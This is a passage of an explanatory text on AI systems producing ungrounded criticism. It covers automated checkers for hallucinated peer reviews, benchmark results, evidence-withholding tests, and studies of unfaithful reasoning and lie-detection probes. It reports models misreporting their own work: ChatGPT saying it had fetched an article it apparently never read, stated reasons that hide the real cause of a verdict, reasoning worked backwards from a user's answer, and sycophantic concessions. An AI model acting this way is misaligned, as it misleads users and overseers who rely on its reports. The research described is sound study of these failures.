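Guinzburg could easily catch the problem because she had written the essays and knew which sentences were hers. An agent who gave ChatGPT the same links would have had no reason to suspect an invented quotation. The screenshots show the exact exchange, which most complaints about chatbots don't include. But they cover only one conversation with one version of ChatGPT, and a version with working web access might have read the essays and given useful advice.

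Another blogger, ghostsmachine, tried something similar after reading a post that was probably Guinzburg's. *When The Oracle Lies* recounts that ChatGPT, given a link to one of the blogger's own pieces, replied that it had "pulled the article". A user can't tell from that reply whether the software fetched the page. The failed uploads described earlier cause similar confusion, but a link is riskier in one respect, because a user can often see that an attached file has loaded, while a link looks complete even if the model never receives the page. Pasting the text into the chat avoids the problem.

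### How such cases come to light

Each of these cases became public through an unusual event. A source gave ProPublica the VA tool's code and its list of flagged contracts. The Texas accusation spread because someone posted it on Reddit, and Guinzburg published her own screenshots. In the grants case, the government first handed over 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT, only after McMahon issued a court order for a fuller search.

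A false criticism leaves no public trace unless someone leaks it, posts it or takes it to court, so false criticisms of job applicants could easily go unrecorded. An employer might ask a model to screen applicants and give a reason for each rejection, such as "no management experience". Checking that reason means comparing it with the résumé or the interview, but the applicant may never see the reason. Comparing rejection rates between men and women, or between ethnic groups, would not show whether the reasons are true, because a model could reject every group at the same rate and still invent its reasons. It could also discriminate while citing only true facts.

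The cases show that people act on ungrounded criticism and illustrate some of the ways it arises. The ceiling-lift contract was judged with no information about it, the flap books were labeled "DEI" in answer to a vague question, nothing in the Texas essays could show who wrote them, and ChatGPT discussed Guinzburg's work without reading it. The cases don't show how often any of this happens. ProPublica's examples from the two thousand flagged contracts are ones that reporters and experts found striking, and many of the other flags may have been reasonable.

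Someone could use the VA's records to estimate how often the model's reasons for flagging contracts were false. This would mean drawing a few hundred flagged contracts at random, giving the complete documents to people who know how the hospitals work, and counting the false reasons. Adding a second sample, of contracts the tool did not flag, would give the reviewers some sound verdicts to check and keep them from assuming that the tool had got every contract wrong.

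## Checking a criticism against the document

Auditing a few hundred contracts or a conference's reviews by hand takes a lot of expert time. When the document is available, software can do part of the work by comparing each claim in a review with the text. Some recent checkers do this well. Others wrongly flag a lot of fair criticism, so they also find fault without grounds.

### From a review to separate claims

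A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the review into claims. "The study is small and has no comparison group" contains two, and one can be true while the other is false.
2. It sets opinions aside. "The writing is dull" gives it nothing to look up.
3. It retrieves the passages of the paper that seem most relevant to each claim. A common method scores passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight.
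4. It decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.

The result "not addressed" is the hardest to interpret. If a reviewer writes that the paper used four datasets and no retrieved passage mentions four datasets, the claim looks unsupported. But if a reviewer writes that something is missing from the paper and no retrieved passage mentions it, the claim may be true, or the search may have missed the right page.

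Suppose a reviewer criticizes a paper for reporting no ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see how much each part contributes. The paper does report one, in a table on page 27 titled "Results without the memory module". The word "ablation" doesn't appear there, so the search returns three passages from the main text that describe the complete system. The checker finds nothing in them that contradicts the reviewer and lets the false criticism stand.

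One table is enough to refute the criticism that a paper has no ablation, but confirming it requires checking the whole paper, including the appendices. Even a good search leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose that 80% of papers in a field have an ablation and that the search finds it in 90% of those. Out of 100 papers, the search would find nothing in the 20 that have no ablation and in 8 that do. The criticism would be false for 8 of those 28 papers, or 29%.

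### Errors planted in human reviews

To test checkers, Lin and colleagues planted errors in human-written reviews. They collected 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. Because these reviews could already contain errors, the researchers used a model to keep only those that agreed with a senior reviewer's summary of all the reviews of the same paper.

A model then chose one of 205 error types to suit a given sentence and rewrote the sentence to contain that error. It might change a number in a sentence about results or credit a finding to the wrong source. A final check discarded any rewrite that still meant the same as the original.

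That check compares the new sentence with the old one, not with the paper, so some labels may be wrong. If a reviewer had miscounted a paper's four datasets as three and the model changed "three" to "four", the benchmark would label the correct sentence a hallucination.

Lin and colleagues score checkers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a checker's verdicts match the right ones. A perfect checker scores 1, one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. When half the reviews contain an error, it can be written with the detection rate r and the false alarm rate f from earlier:

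MCC = (r − f) / √((r + f)(2 − r − f))

A checker that flags altered and unaltered reviews equally often scores 0, however many errors it catches. The table gives results for whole reviews of NeurIPS 2024 papers. The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall if half the reviews were altered, as the published accuracy figures suggest.

| Checker | Altered reviews flagged | Unaltered reviews flagged | MCC |
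|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, a general fact-checker | 45% | 43% | 0.03 |
| True-NLI, a general fact-checker | 56% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 89% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B with a prompt | 61% | 36% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B after training on the benchmark | 85% | 4% | 0.81 |

Lin and colleagues tested four general fact-checkers built for tasks such as checking summaries. None scored above 0.03, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.2 caught most of the altered reviews, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything.

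GPT-5.2 did much better on single sentences, with an MCC of 0.56. Reviews in the collection average 27 sentences, so even a 4% false alarm rate per sentence would flag about two thirds of sound reviews if the errors were independent.

The effect of retrieval depended on the prompt. When prompted to list the supporting and contradicting evidence before deciding, Qwen3-32B flagged about 34% of unaltered reviews with the whole paper and about 63% with only the retrieved passages. The rate was presumably higher with retrieval because the model treated claims as unsupported when the search had missed their evidence. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, the results were nearly the same with either input.

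The trained detector's score of 0.81 may overstate its ability to find errors. In the benchmark, a model wrote every altered sentence and people wrote the others, so a detector could learn to spot the model's style. Lin and colleagues tested this partly by having two other models insert the errors. Performance hardly changed, but those altered sentences also came from models.

### Twenty errors in 1,161 real reviews

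A better test uses errors that reviewers made themselves. Two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 reviews that contained a hallucination by the benchmark's definition. Lin and colleagues then ran several checkers on the same reviews.

| Checker | Faulty reviews found (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Share of flags that were right |
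|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after training on the benchmark | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B with a prompt | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a prompt | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector found every faulty review but also flagged 22.1% of the sound ones. Because faulty reviews were so rare, an area chair who trusted its flags would be wrong about 93% of the time. It could still be useful for screening, since a person would have to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161.

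Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 faulty reviews and raised three false alarms, while the trained detector raised 252. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance, but Opus 4.7's detection rate of 85% is imprecise because there were only 20 faulty reviews. By the general formula for the MCC, Opus 4.7 scores about 0.85 on these reviews and the trained detector about 0.24. On the benchmark, the trained detectors had beaten every prompted model, but Opus 4.7 wasn't among those tested.

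The trained detector's false alarms also suggest that the benchmark was easier than real reviewing. The version trained on altered ICLR reviews had a false alarm rate of 22.1% on real reviews, while its results on altered NeurIPS reviews imply a rate of about 13%. Some false alarms occurred when reviewers repeated a paper's own exaggerated claims, which the detector correctly found unsupported.

In a separate check, experts read 200 flagged passages from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 errors. Several were slips that hardly matter to an author, such as writing "phi-3" for a model called Phi-2. Two exaggerated how good the paper's results were. One was clearly ungrounded criticism. The reviewer complained that a paper contradicted itself by linking the "minimax" strategy to two different kinds of game. The paper had linked one of them to "maximax", a different strategy, so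 there was no contradiction.

### The premises a reviewer leaves out

A criticism can also fail because of something the reviewer assumed but didn't write. Consider "The paper reports no ablation, so nobody can tell which part of the system produces the gain". It needs at least three premises:

- The paper reports no ablation.
- The system has more than one part.
- Only an ablation could show which part produces the gain.

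The reviewer stated only the first claim, that the paper has no ablation. The last claim could still be false if the paper compares its system with an earlier one that differs in only one part. The criticism would then fail, and a checker that looked up only the stated claim would miss this.

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) automates this reconstruction. A model lists the premises and the conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. The translation goes to a solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. If the solver finds that the premises could be true and the conclusion false, a premise is missing and the model tries again. Another check tests whether the result still matches what the reviewer meant. The loop runs at most ten times.

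Fifteen graduate students in AI then spent 244 hours rating points from human-written reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses were false or rested on a false premise, and that 26.4% of the questions were already answered in the paper. Ryu and colleagues call both kinds of point "misinformed".

The rate is also far higher than the one Lin and colleagues found. If every review listed five weaknesses and each had a 15.2% chance of being misinformed, 56% of reviews would contain at least one misinformed weakness, compared with 1.7% in the NeurIPS sample. The two sets of experts evidently applied different standards. Lin and colleagues looked for conflicts with the paper, while the students also counted false assumptions and could draw on their own knowledge. By the students' standard, some of the trained detector's 252 false alarms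 might count as real errors.

Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then tried to identify the misinformed points. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.48, only moderately better than the score of about 0.30 they would have got by flagging every point. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of misinformed points found, and a perfect score is 1.

The test was hard in ways that had little to do with reasoning. The models received the main text and tables but not the figures or appendices, so they couldn't have found an ablation on page 27. The students also disagreed with one another. Even after they had rechecked the points on which they differed most, their median agreement across the five groups was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did worst on assertions without a stated reason, many of which were partly opinions.

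Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at identifying misinformed weaknesses when it checked their premises one at a time. Its F1 was 0.14 when it judged each reasoned weakness as a whole, and 0.47 when it judged each premise and counted the weakness as misinformed if any premise was false. Part of that rise may come from this rule, which gives the checker more errors to find. But its agreement with the students' five-point ratings also rose, from 0.12 for whole weaknesses to 0.39 for single premises.

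The authors' replies to their reviewers also raised Claude Sonnet 4's F1 on reasoned weaknesses, from 0.40 to 0.49, but didn't help with the questions. Authors know where their evidence is, so a reply can direct the checker to the right page, but they also have an interest in the verdict. A sensible compromise might be to let them supply only page numbers and passages.

### Checking reviews that models write

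In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) test a checker on model-written reviews. In one example, a review complains that a paper doesn't extend its method to problems with more than two categories, though an appendix section does this. They argue that a human reviewer who hasn't read a paper tends to write something short and vague, whereas a model that has misread it writes a long, detailed review. A review's length and polish therefore don't show whether its criticisms are accurate.

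Four models wrote 1,800 reviews of 50 ICLR 2025 papers. Some prompts told the model to act as a competent reviewer, and others as one with a particular bad habit, such as misreading the trends in figures. Eighteen experienced reviewers then rated the reviews. The labels came from these ratings rather than the prompts, because a model told to misread a figure may still read it correctly.

In TADDLE, a coordinating model receives the review and the paper's abstract and selects which of four tools to use. One checks claims against the paper, one sorts the errors by type, one checks whether the criticisms come with usable advice, and one checks for bias and hostility. A small trained model combines the results into a verdict.

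The test used 90 reviews by a model whose reviews Duan and Li had left out of the training data. The experts had rated 28 of the 90 deficient. On average, TADDLE caught about 21 of the 28 and wrongly flagged about two of the other 62. Its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative, but with so few reviews the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This F1 doesn't measure how well TADDLE finds ungrounded criticism, because a review could also count as deficient for being hostile or unhelpful. In Duan and Li's own ablation, F1 fell to 0.74 without the fact-checking tool and further, to 0.68, without the tool for bias and hostility.

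Even these comparisons are shaky. Turning off searches of outside literature lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, or about eight reviews. But at the rate Duan and Li report, the system would have searched only about four times in the whole test, so at least half the drop must have had another cause.

TADDLE also works from shortened appendices, in which each subsection is summarized in at most 500 tokens, roughly 375 words. A summary can easily leave out a table, so when a checker confirms that something is missing from a paper, it should report whether it searched the full text or a summary.

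### Reviewers that look for evidence as they write

A reviewing system can also gather evidence before it finishes the review. *REVIEWGROUNDER* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a draft from a small model trained on existing reviews. Such drafts tend to be shallow. Of three other components, one then searches for related papers, one examines the method, and one compares the draft's remarks about results with the tables and figures. A final component corrects errors and ties each criticism to a part of the paper under review.

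A model graded the reviews on eight criteria. Seven were worth 0 to 2 points each, and the eighth subtracted up to 2 points for false or contradictory claims.

| System | Overall (maximum 14) | Criticism backed by evidence | False or contradictory claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVIEWGROUNDER | 10.77 | 1.48 | −0.12 |
| DeepReviewer-14B, a trained reviewer | 7.90 | 0.35 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.80 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
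| GPT-4.1 | 7.66 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Li and colleagues' REVIEWGROUNDER backed its criticism with evidence far more often than the other systems, but GPT-4.1 lost fewer points for false claims. Li and colleagues write that their system led on every criterion, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.

A possible explanation is that the system looks for evidence after it has drafted its complaints. A passage about the training procedure can make "the training procedure is unclear" look better supported without making it true. GPT-4.1's reviews contained less evidence, and a review with fewer specific claims is less likely to contain a wrong one. The difference is also small on a scale of two points.

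The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that did the evidence-gathering and final rewriting in REVIEWGROUNDER, so its scores may have been biased towards its own output. Li and colleagues had experts rate reviews of 120 papers, and the ratings closely matched the grader's. But all of those reviews came from REVIEWGROUNDER, so the comparison can't show whether the grader scored competing systems fairly.

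Removing the component that checks results lowered the overall score the most, to 10.02. Without the literature search, the score was 10.66. On this test, careful use of the submitted paper mattered more than outside reading, though the result might differ on a test with more questions about originality.

### Training against false complaints

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) made the check part of training. Their model lists its criticisms of a paper, and other models score the list. Precision is the share of criticisms that have correct premises and raise a serious concern. Recall is the share of known serious concerns that the list covers. The reward is the F1 score of precision and recall.

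This reward removes the incentive to pad a list. Suppose a paper has six known concerns and the critic correctly names three. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its reward is 0.67. If it adds six unfounded complaints, its precision drops to 0.33 and its reward to 0.40.

But a critic that finds a paper sound earns no reward, because an empty list covers none of the known concerns. A critic trained this way still has an incentive to name something, unless the training set includes sound papers and rewards an empty list for them.

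The training data include 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers. People wrote about three fifths of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 judged that 45.0% were not sound. That is about three times the share of misinformed weaknesses in *ReviewScore*, but the two figures aren't equivalent, because "not sound" here includes criticisms whose premises GPT-5.4 was unsure about. On a sample of 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4's soundness ratings agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

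*PaperCritic* reports that a model with four billion parameters outperformed much larger ones on held-out papers from the same collection. Training on conference papers also improved its reviews of *Nature*-family papers, code and legal contracts, which suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond one field. GPT-5.4 labelled the training data and graded most of these tests, so the model may partly have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. The paper reports that the gains held up with a different grader.

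### Keeping the sources from the critic

An opposite design withholds the sources and confines the critic to problems visible in the draft. Suppose a critic receives a report on the reading study but not the data behind it. It can fairly object that the report gives a seven-point gain without a source, or that two sections give different numbers of pupils. It has no basis for claiming that the data show a smaller gain.

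Restricting the critic to the draft makes its criticisms easier to check, because they all concern text that the author also has. It can also reveal a gap that a critic with the sources might fill in without noticing. But the critic can't catch a draft that misreports its sources consistently, so a second checker has to compare the two. The critic also needs an instruction to keep to the draft, because models often describe material they haven't received.

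### Running the code

For criticism of a program, *Beyond the Verdict* uses a stronger check, which is to find an input that makes the program fail. Suppose a critic says that a function for averaging marks crashes when a class has no pupils. The critic writes a test that passes the function an empty list and states the expected result, such as "no marks". If the function tries to divide by zero and crashes, anyone can repeat the failure without trusting the critic's account of the code.

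A failing test can itself be wrong. A crash on an empty list isn't a fault if the program's requirements guarantee at least one pupil per class. The expected answer may also be wrong, for example because the critic miscalculated an average by hand. A careful reviewer checks the input and the expected answer against the requirements before accepting the test. If the test then passes after a fix, with nothing else changed, that helps show that the criticism identified the cause.

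Unlike a claim that an ablation is missing, a claim that a program has a bug can be confirmed with a single example. Showing that the program has no bugs would require testing every permitted input or a mathematical proof. A critic that can't produce a failing test may not have found the right input, so its complaint should count as unconfirmed, especially if the fault depends on unusual timing or on hardware the critic doesn't have.

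To support a security complaint, a demonstration has to start from something an attacker could control and end in harm, such as reading another user's data. A crash alone is not enough. If the attacker must already be able to edit the program's files, the supposed attack may give them nothing new. Many of the reports that curl's maintainers classed as "just a bug" would have failed this test.

Some criticisms of papers can also be checked this way. A reviewer who says that an average doesn't match its table can recalculate it, and one who doubts a result can run the code if the authors have published it. Criticisms such as "the code is hard to maintain" or "the question isn't important" can't be checked by recalculating a number or running code.

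## Testing whether the stated reason produced the verdict

Comparing a criticism with the paper shows whether the criticism is true, but not whether the critic got it from the paper. To find out what a criticism depends on, researchers have to change something, such as the paper, the request or the model's internal activity, and see whether the criticism changes too.

### Withholding or swapping the document

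An evidence-removal test asks for the same judgement with the document withheld or swapped. Suppose an author wants to test a chatbot that has criticised her paper. She asks for a review 20 times with the paper attached and 20 times without it. Each request starts a new conversation, with the same wording and no saved notes. She then shuffles the 40 reviews, groups complaints that mean the same thing, and counts the reviews that contain each one. Her results (invented here) look like this:

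| Complaint | Reviews with the paper | Reviews without it |
|---|---|---|
| "No ablation study" | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| "Table 3 does not add up" | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The remark about Table 3 depends on the paper. If the paper made no difference, a split as uneven as nine to zero would occur about once in 800 such tests. The ablation complaint is almost as common without the paper, so finding it in a review doesn't indicate that the model looked for an ablation study.

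Neither result shows whether the complaint is true. The paper may really lack an ablation study, and Table 3 may add up correctly if the model misread a column.

Asadi and colleagues' version of this test for images would compare the overall spread of answers with and without the image, and treat similar spreads as a sign that the model isn't grounding its reasoning in the image. This can miss real dependence on the image. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays are normal and a model reads every one correctly. Without the images, it might still guess "normal" half the time. The two spreads would then be identical, even though the model used every image it received. Comparing the answers scan by scan avoids this problem.

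The ablation result is ambiguous for a similar reason. A model that reports a missing ablation study without seeing the paper may still check the paper when given it, and correctly report that there isn't one. Withholding the paper can't distinguish this model from one that never checks, so the author could instead add an ablation study to a copy and request 20 more reviews. If the complaint nearly disappears, the model does check. If it still appears in 18 reviews, the model is ignoring the added study.

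Removing or adding a passage also changes a paper's length and flow, so an edit needs a control. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used a control to test whether models mark papers down for admitting their limitations. Guo deleted the statements of limitations from one copy of each of 21 papers, and a similar amount of background text from another copy. Two GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the copies without limitations slightly *lower*, by between 1 and 1.5 percentile points on average, which could be chance. Admitting limitations therefore did little or nothing to lower a paper's rank. The test compared scores, so it doesn't show whether models copy their complaints from the limitations section.

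The test can also mislead if the model remembers the paper. The model might then make a correct, specific complaint without being given the document, and the test would wrongly suggest that the complaint had no basis. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that had already been accepted by, rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR 2026, the model recognised 28. It named a first author for 27 of those and was right every time. It recognised only 2 of 30 submissions to ICLR 2027, so very recent or unpublished papers are better for this test.

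Some models will notice that the paper is missing and decline to review it. If 15 of the 20 do so, the zero for Table 3 means much less. Attaching a different paper on a similar subject solves this by giving the model something to review. The substitute should contain an ablation study, because otherwise the complaint could be true of both papers.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that its 23,652 model reviews cost an average of 5.8 cents each, so 40 would cost about $2.30. Grouping the complaints takes more effort than generating the reviews.

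### Asking the same question many times

Repeated sampling uses only the original document. The idea is that a model gives the same answer each time if it knows something, and different answers if it is making something up. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model answers a question several times, and another model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

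H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give about 3.3. A high value is a warning that the answer is arbitrary.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't catch errors a model makes consistently, which is a serious weakness when the error is a stock complaint. Applied to whether each complaint appears in the author's 20 reviews of her paper, the formula gives 0.47 for the ablation complaint and 0.99 for the one about Table 3, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. The ablation complaint therefore looks more reliable, even though it hardly depends on the paper and the Table 3 complaint does.

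This comparison is a little unfair, because leaving Table 3 out of a review is not the same as judging that the table adds up. Asking about each claim directly is better, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they split biographies into claims and asked questions about each one. But a model that always defaults to "there is no ablation study" would still give a consistent answer.

Repetition can also come from the review form. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how similar peer reviews have become, found that ICLR's 2023 review form increased the overlap between reviews.

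Recent studies of repeated reviews have mostly looked at scores. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each, for *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, the ten scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers. (The headline gets this backwards, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did *not* drift.)

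Voss argues that even a one-point change between two reviews of the same paper is a basic failure. That is too harsh. A reviewer that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores in a row for only about 57% of papers.

Small changes in score matter more when a model gives every paper nearly the same score. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 papers three times each from their abstracts. The standard deviation of a paper's three scores averaged only 0.23 points, but the reliability coefficient was 0.417, which counts as poor. The coefficient compares variation between runs with variation between papers, and nearly every paper scored between 6 and 8, so even small fluctuations could change their ranking.

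A reviewer can also be consistent because it approves almost everything. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, a system called Jev changed its rating in 5% of repeat reviews. In one part of the experiment, it rated 99% of 150 papers "weak accept" or higher, whereas ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of valid submissions.

Guo found that two versions of the same model can each be consistent and still disagree. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released that September, reviewed the same 183 submissions to ICLR 2027. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of them and Opus 5.5 only 10%. On 95 papers, the older version favoured acceptance and the newer one rejection, and the reverse never happened. Yet when Guo ran each version again on a sample of up to 24 papers, the verdict switched between acceptance and rejection on only one paper per version. Both versions would do well on a repetition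 test, even though they can't both be right about those 95 papers.

### When the verdict comes first

Some systems supply the reasons after a person has chosen the verdict. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) presents one for peer reviewers. The reviewer types a short judgement, such as "The novelty of this paper is good", and a model looks for support in the paper under review. The model proposes two to five angles and writes a comment for each. The reviewer then chooses one, asks for changes or rejects them all.

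The system is meant to keep a person responsible for the judgement. Six doctoral students tried it on 14 papers and made 81 requests. They accepted a comment immediately in 72.8% of the requests and rejected every comment in 16.1%. They said they felt responsible for the finished reviews because the claims were their own.

Evidence that the model found after the reviewer's verdict can't have been the reviewer's original reason for it. The evidence may still be good, and the reviewer may have had the same point in mind. If the reviewer didn't, an author could refute the whole comment without addressing whatever led to the verdict.

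Lu and colleagues had o3-mini check comments on strengths and weaknesses that 12 open models wrote from simulated judgements. To pass, a comment's evidence had to be both real and sufficient. Depending on the model, 34% to 56% of the first drafts that reached this check failed it. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were due to fabricated evidence.

The check was also poorly suited to finding fabrication. The instructions for o3-mini list the judgement, the model's comment and a human comment as its inputs, but not the paper, so it would often have been unable to tell an invented result from a real one. They also don't require evidence for complaints that something is missing, such as "The paper lacks human evaluation", so a false "no ablation study" could go unnoticed. When two people who had read the papers made the same check on a small sample, they agreed with each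 other 83% of the time, and o3-mini agreed with each of them 72% of the time.

The models also differed in how specific their comments were. Given the same judgements, the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote remarks that would suit almost any paper, such as "The evaluation is not comprehensive". Qwen3-32B wrote a question about why the paper used its particular marketplaces and languages. That question reflects some of the paper's content, though a specific objection can still be wrong.

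Giving a model different verdicts on the same paper tests more directly whether its reasons follow the verdict. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) gave a reviewing model every possible score in turn. According to Guo, the score changed the evidence the review presented. The paper stayed the same, so the model must have been selecting or inventing evidence partly to suit the score. Selection alone needn't produce false statements, because most papers have both real strengths and real weaknesses.

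### Does the written reasoning give the real cause?

Models often explain their answers step by step, and some write out long reasoning before they answer. Experimenters test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model weak evidence against one of two people, then swapped the evidence so that it pointed to the other. In some cases, the model blamed the same person both times, relying on the evidence in one answer and dismissing it in the other.

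*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

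The same method works for criticism. A researcher could ask for reviews of the reading study with and without a remark that a student wrote it, and check whether any harsher reviews mention the remark.

Tracing a model's internal activity can sometimes show what actually produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the "can't answer" features described earlier, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by five. The user in the prompt said he had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. The calculation looked ordinary, but the tracing showed that the model had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

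To separate newer models' criticism from their verdicts, Guo removed every score and recommendation from each review, then asked the same model in a new conversation what rating the remaining text supported. In some runs, the model also received the paper. The table gives the share of papers that each model favoured accepting.

| Model | In its original review | From its critique alone | From its critique and the paper |
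|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29% | 8% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If the written strengths and weaknesses fully explained the verdicts, the first two columns should match. For Opus 4.6 they differ by 46 points, so the model was recommending papers that its own critiques often didn't support. Supplying the paper removed more than half of this gap, which suggests that the model was responding partly to qualities its review hadn't mentioned. Its stated reasons were incomplete, but not necessarily invented. Guo cites work that found a similar gap in human reviews, where scores inferred from the text differed from the scores the reviewers gave. The samples were small, with 22 papers for the Opus models and 24 for the others.

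Familiarity may have been one of the unmentioned influences. The review form asked whether the model recognised the paper, and Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 of 39 papers with known ICLR 2026 decisions. It favoured accepting all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. Going by its record on similar papers, it would have favoured accepting only about five. Either recognising a paper made the model more generous, or liking a paper made it seem familiar. Some of its claims of recognition were almost certainly false, because they included 19 newer submissions that first appeared on the preprint site arXiv three to nine months after the model's release. Opus 5.5 showed no link between recognition and acceptance.

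A harsh verdict is not a sign that the reasons are invented. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses that two Opus versions had listed for 30 papers, and rated 87% of those from Opus 4.6 as supported by the text, compared with 83% of those from the much harsher Opus 5.5. The two versions differed more in how many weaknesses they listed, with a median of 12 per paper for Opus 4.6 and 27 for Opus 5.5.

### Signals inside the model

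A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true or supported. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on simple statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements. The probes correctly classified 71% to 83% of statements as true or false, depending on the model.

Later probes work while the model is writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained one to flag invented names, dates and citations. On Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen invented item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5.

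A probe like this might catch a review that cites a nonexistent paper. It would help less with "The study has no comparison group", which contains no name or date to flag. Many ungrounded criticisms claim that something is absent, and negative statements are particularly difficult for probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements did not work on negated ones.

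Neither these teams nor Nguyen and colleagues, whose classifier judged whether a model could answer a question, tested a probe on criticism. A suitable test would need criticisms that experts had already checked, including many correct ones, and a critic whose internal activity the researchers could read. Outside researchers therefore couldn't run it on most commercial models. Even a good probe might miss a critic that had misread a table but showed no internal sign of doubt.

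### What a concession is worth

People often test a criticism by disputing it, as the lawyer Guttenbeil does. But models also abandon correct claims when disputed, so a concession does not prove that the model knew its criticism was baseless.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues challenged models' correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Newer models may give in less often, and the kind of challenge also affects the result. In Tanveer's mathematics experiment, the solver usually kept its correct answer when a copy of itself wrongly rejected that answer.

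A concession is useful evidence that a criticism was false only if models give up false criticisms much more often than sound ones. Suppose a model gives up 90% of its false criticisms and 70% of its sound ones, and half of its criticisms are false. A concession then raises the chance that the criticism was false only from 50% to 56%. At these invented rates, a refusal to concede is more informative, because it raises the chance that the criticism was sound from 50% to 75%.

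A user can estimate how easily a model backs down by disputing a criticism known to be right, such as the complaint that nine pupils are missing from the reading study's averages. If the model withdraws that complaint as readily as its claim about the comparison group, neither withdrawal is much evidence that the criticism was wrong. Asking the model which passage answers the criticism is more useful. If it quotes the sentence about the 60 pupils who had ordinary lessons, the user can check the quotation against the summary instead of relying on the model's apology.
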